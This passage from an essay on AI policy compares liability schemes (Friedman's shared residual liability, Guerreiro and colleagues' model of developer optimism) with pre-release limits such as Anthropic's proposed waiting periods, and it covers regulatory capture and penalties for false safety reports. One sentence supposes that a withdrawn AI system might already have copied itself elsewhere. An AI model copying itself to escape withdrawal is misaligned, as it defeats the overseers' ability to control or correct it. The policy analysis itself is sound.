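Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that if one frontier developer cannot pay in full for a catastrophe, the others should cover the rest. Each company's share would depend on how risky it was, which a regulator would estimate from measures such as its computing power, the size of its models and its AI revenue. He takes the idea from American state funds in which insurers pay the claims of one that fails.

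Suppose there are five frontier developers and each could pay $150 billion. One could cover the damage from Hurricane Katrina, which Friedman puts at $125 billion, and all five together could cover a $750 billion disaster. But the Covid-19 pandemic cost the United States about $16 trillion by the estimate he cites, and the five companies could pay less than 5% of that. In practice they might pay even less, because a disaster that discredited AI would reduce the value of every AI company at once. Shared liability would therefore make the most difference for disasters too large for one developer to cover but small enough for the whole industry.

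Friedman hopes the companies will watch each other more closely if they share the losses. They might agree on safety standards or share tools for controlling models, which are hard to sell at a profit because rivals can copy them. But he acknowledges that a developer might take more risks if it expects others to pay. He would usually make the others pay only after the developer at fault had run out of money, so that developer would still lose its own money first.

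His formula could give developers the wrong incentive. Computing power and revenue measure a company's size rather than its caution, so a large, careful developer might owe more than a small, reckless one. A company could reduce its share by staying small, but not by improving its safety tests, unless the regulator found a way to measure them.

Banking history suggests that mutual guarantees work when members can control each other. In *Is Deposit Insurance Necessary?* (1990), Charles Calomiris compared early American schemes in which banks guaranteed one another's debts. Before the Civil War, small groups of banks in Indiana and Ohio accepted unlimited liability for each other and could discipline reckless members. Their schemes did well, and no member bank in Indiana failed in about 30 years. In the early twentieth century, eight states set up looser schemes with hundreds of banks, and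 all eight schemes had collapsed by 1930.

The small number of frontier developers is an advantage for Friedman's scheme. But Indiana's banks could inspect each other's books, while AI developers keep their methods secret from rivals. Anthropic redacted METR's evidence because it might help other developers. The scheme would probably need an inspector all the companies trusted, or a law that let them share information without breaching competition rules.

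### Why charging for harm may not be enough

These proposals mostly try to make developers pay for more of the harm. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) argue in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* that this would not be enough even if developers could pay for all of it, because they may underestimate the danger.

Guerreiro and colleagues model a single developer that can sell an AI system to identical households over two periods. The system harms other people as well as its users, and the harm grows with the number of users. In the first period, the developer can test the system on a limited group. A larger test is more likely to reveal the danger but also does more damage. In the second period, the developer can release the system to everybody or withdraw it. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that the developer is more optimistic about the harm than the rest of society, and that neither side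 changes its mind merely because the other disagrees.

Let V be the value of the system to each user, minus any harm to that user, and let H be the harm each user causes to everyone else. Society wants the developer to release the system only if V is greater than the H society expects. A developer that pays for all actual harm will release the system if V is greater than the H the developer expects. Suppose V is 10, society expects H to be 15, and the developer expects it to be 5. The developer will accept the charge and release a system that society would withdraw, because it doesn't expect to pay much.

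If the two sides had the same expectations, charging for actual harm would produce the right decision. If they disagree, the government could instead charge for expected harm before release. But it would have to correct for the developer's optimism, and developers would pretend to be more worried than they are to reduce the charge.

Guerreiro and colleagues therefore prefer a two-stage rule. The regulator first decides whether the developer can release the system immediately or must test it, and limits the number of people in the test. It then uses the results to approve the system or order its withdrawal. In the model, this works even when the regulator doesn't know what the developer believes. It also works when the developer can't pay for large losses, another situation where charging for actual harm fails.

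The result depends on whose expectations are right. The model evaluates the outcome using society's expectations, so if the developer's optimism is justified, the regulator will block a useful system. The regulator must also understand the test results, and the model assumes that withdrawing a system prevents any further harm. Withdrawal would not stop a system that had copied itself elsewhere or whose weights anybody could download. The model also includes only one developer, so it leaves out racing between companies, which could make early release even more tempting.

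### Limits that apply before harm

Anthropic has moved towards this kind of rule. In 2024, when California was considering an earlier safety bill, the company's policy team favoured a focus "on deterrence rather than pre-harm enforcement", as quoted by Weil. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei outlined a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, and would place evaluators inside the leading companies. It would let the government block risky training and would make developers wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposed a general pause.

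David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026). Economists use this term for dominant companies shaping their industry's regulation to suit themselves. Guerreiro and colleagues list regulatory capture as a serious risk of regulating AI.

There is some reason to suspect it here, because a company with billions in revenue can afford inspectors and lawyers more easily than a new competitor can. Anthropic also gave Congress a draft bill that would have overridden many state laws. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged the bill not clearly better than passing nothing. The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin complained that it seemed to set a very high bar for the federal government to block an AI company. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the matter better.

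But a mandatory wait would mainly burden the developers with the strongest models, including Anthropic, and a law could exempt small companies, as New York's does. Anthropic's change of position since 2024 fits either explanation, because both its market power and the danger of its models have grown. More useful questions are who would set the thresholds, whether new companies could meet them, and whether the regulator could refuse a request from Anthropic.

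Limits set in advance have a strong advantage over liability when an error could be ruinous. Damages require a solvent company, living victims and a working court, and a large enough catastrophe could leave none of these. A developer that sincerely underestimates the risk may not be deterred by the threat of damages, and if the catastrophe kills everyone, nobody is left to learn from the developer's failure. A limit can work even if the developer is overconfident, provided that someone can enforce it.

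Limits are also costly when they turn out to be unnecessary. Suppose a new system would produce benefits worth $1 billion a day, partly by finding medicines sooner. A 90-day wait would cost $90 billion. To be worthwhile, it would have to reduce the chance of a $13 trillion catastrophe by more than about 0.7 percentage points. People who disagree about the danger will disagree about whether it does. But an unnecessary wait would delay the benefits by only three months, while allowing a dangerous system to be released might be impossible to correct.

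### What exposure to loss can still add

Liability remains useful when the developer is still solvent after the harm and a victim can sue. According to comments published by the Institute for Law & AI, liability grows automatically with the risk and lets the company choose its own precautions. The engineers who built a system may know a cheaper way to prevent an accident than any regulator does. Liability can also cover dangers that the rule-writers did not foresee. Most of the lawsuits against OpenAI concern ordinary users, whom a law about catastrophic risks would not have helped.

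Penalties could also make prior limits work better, because a regulator that approves systems before release depends on what developers tell it. The penalty should be for lying or hiding results, whether or not the system does any harm. After Enron, Congress made chief executives certify their companies' financial statements, and anyone who knowingly certifies a false one can go to prison. A similar rule for safety reports would apply to the people who make the decisions. It would not punish an honest mistake, which matters because even auditors do not yet know how to measure the risk.
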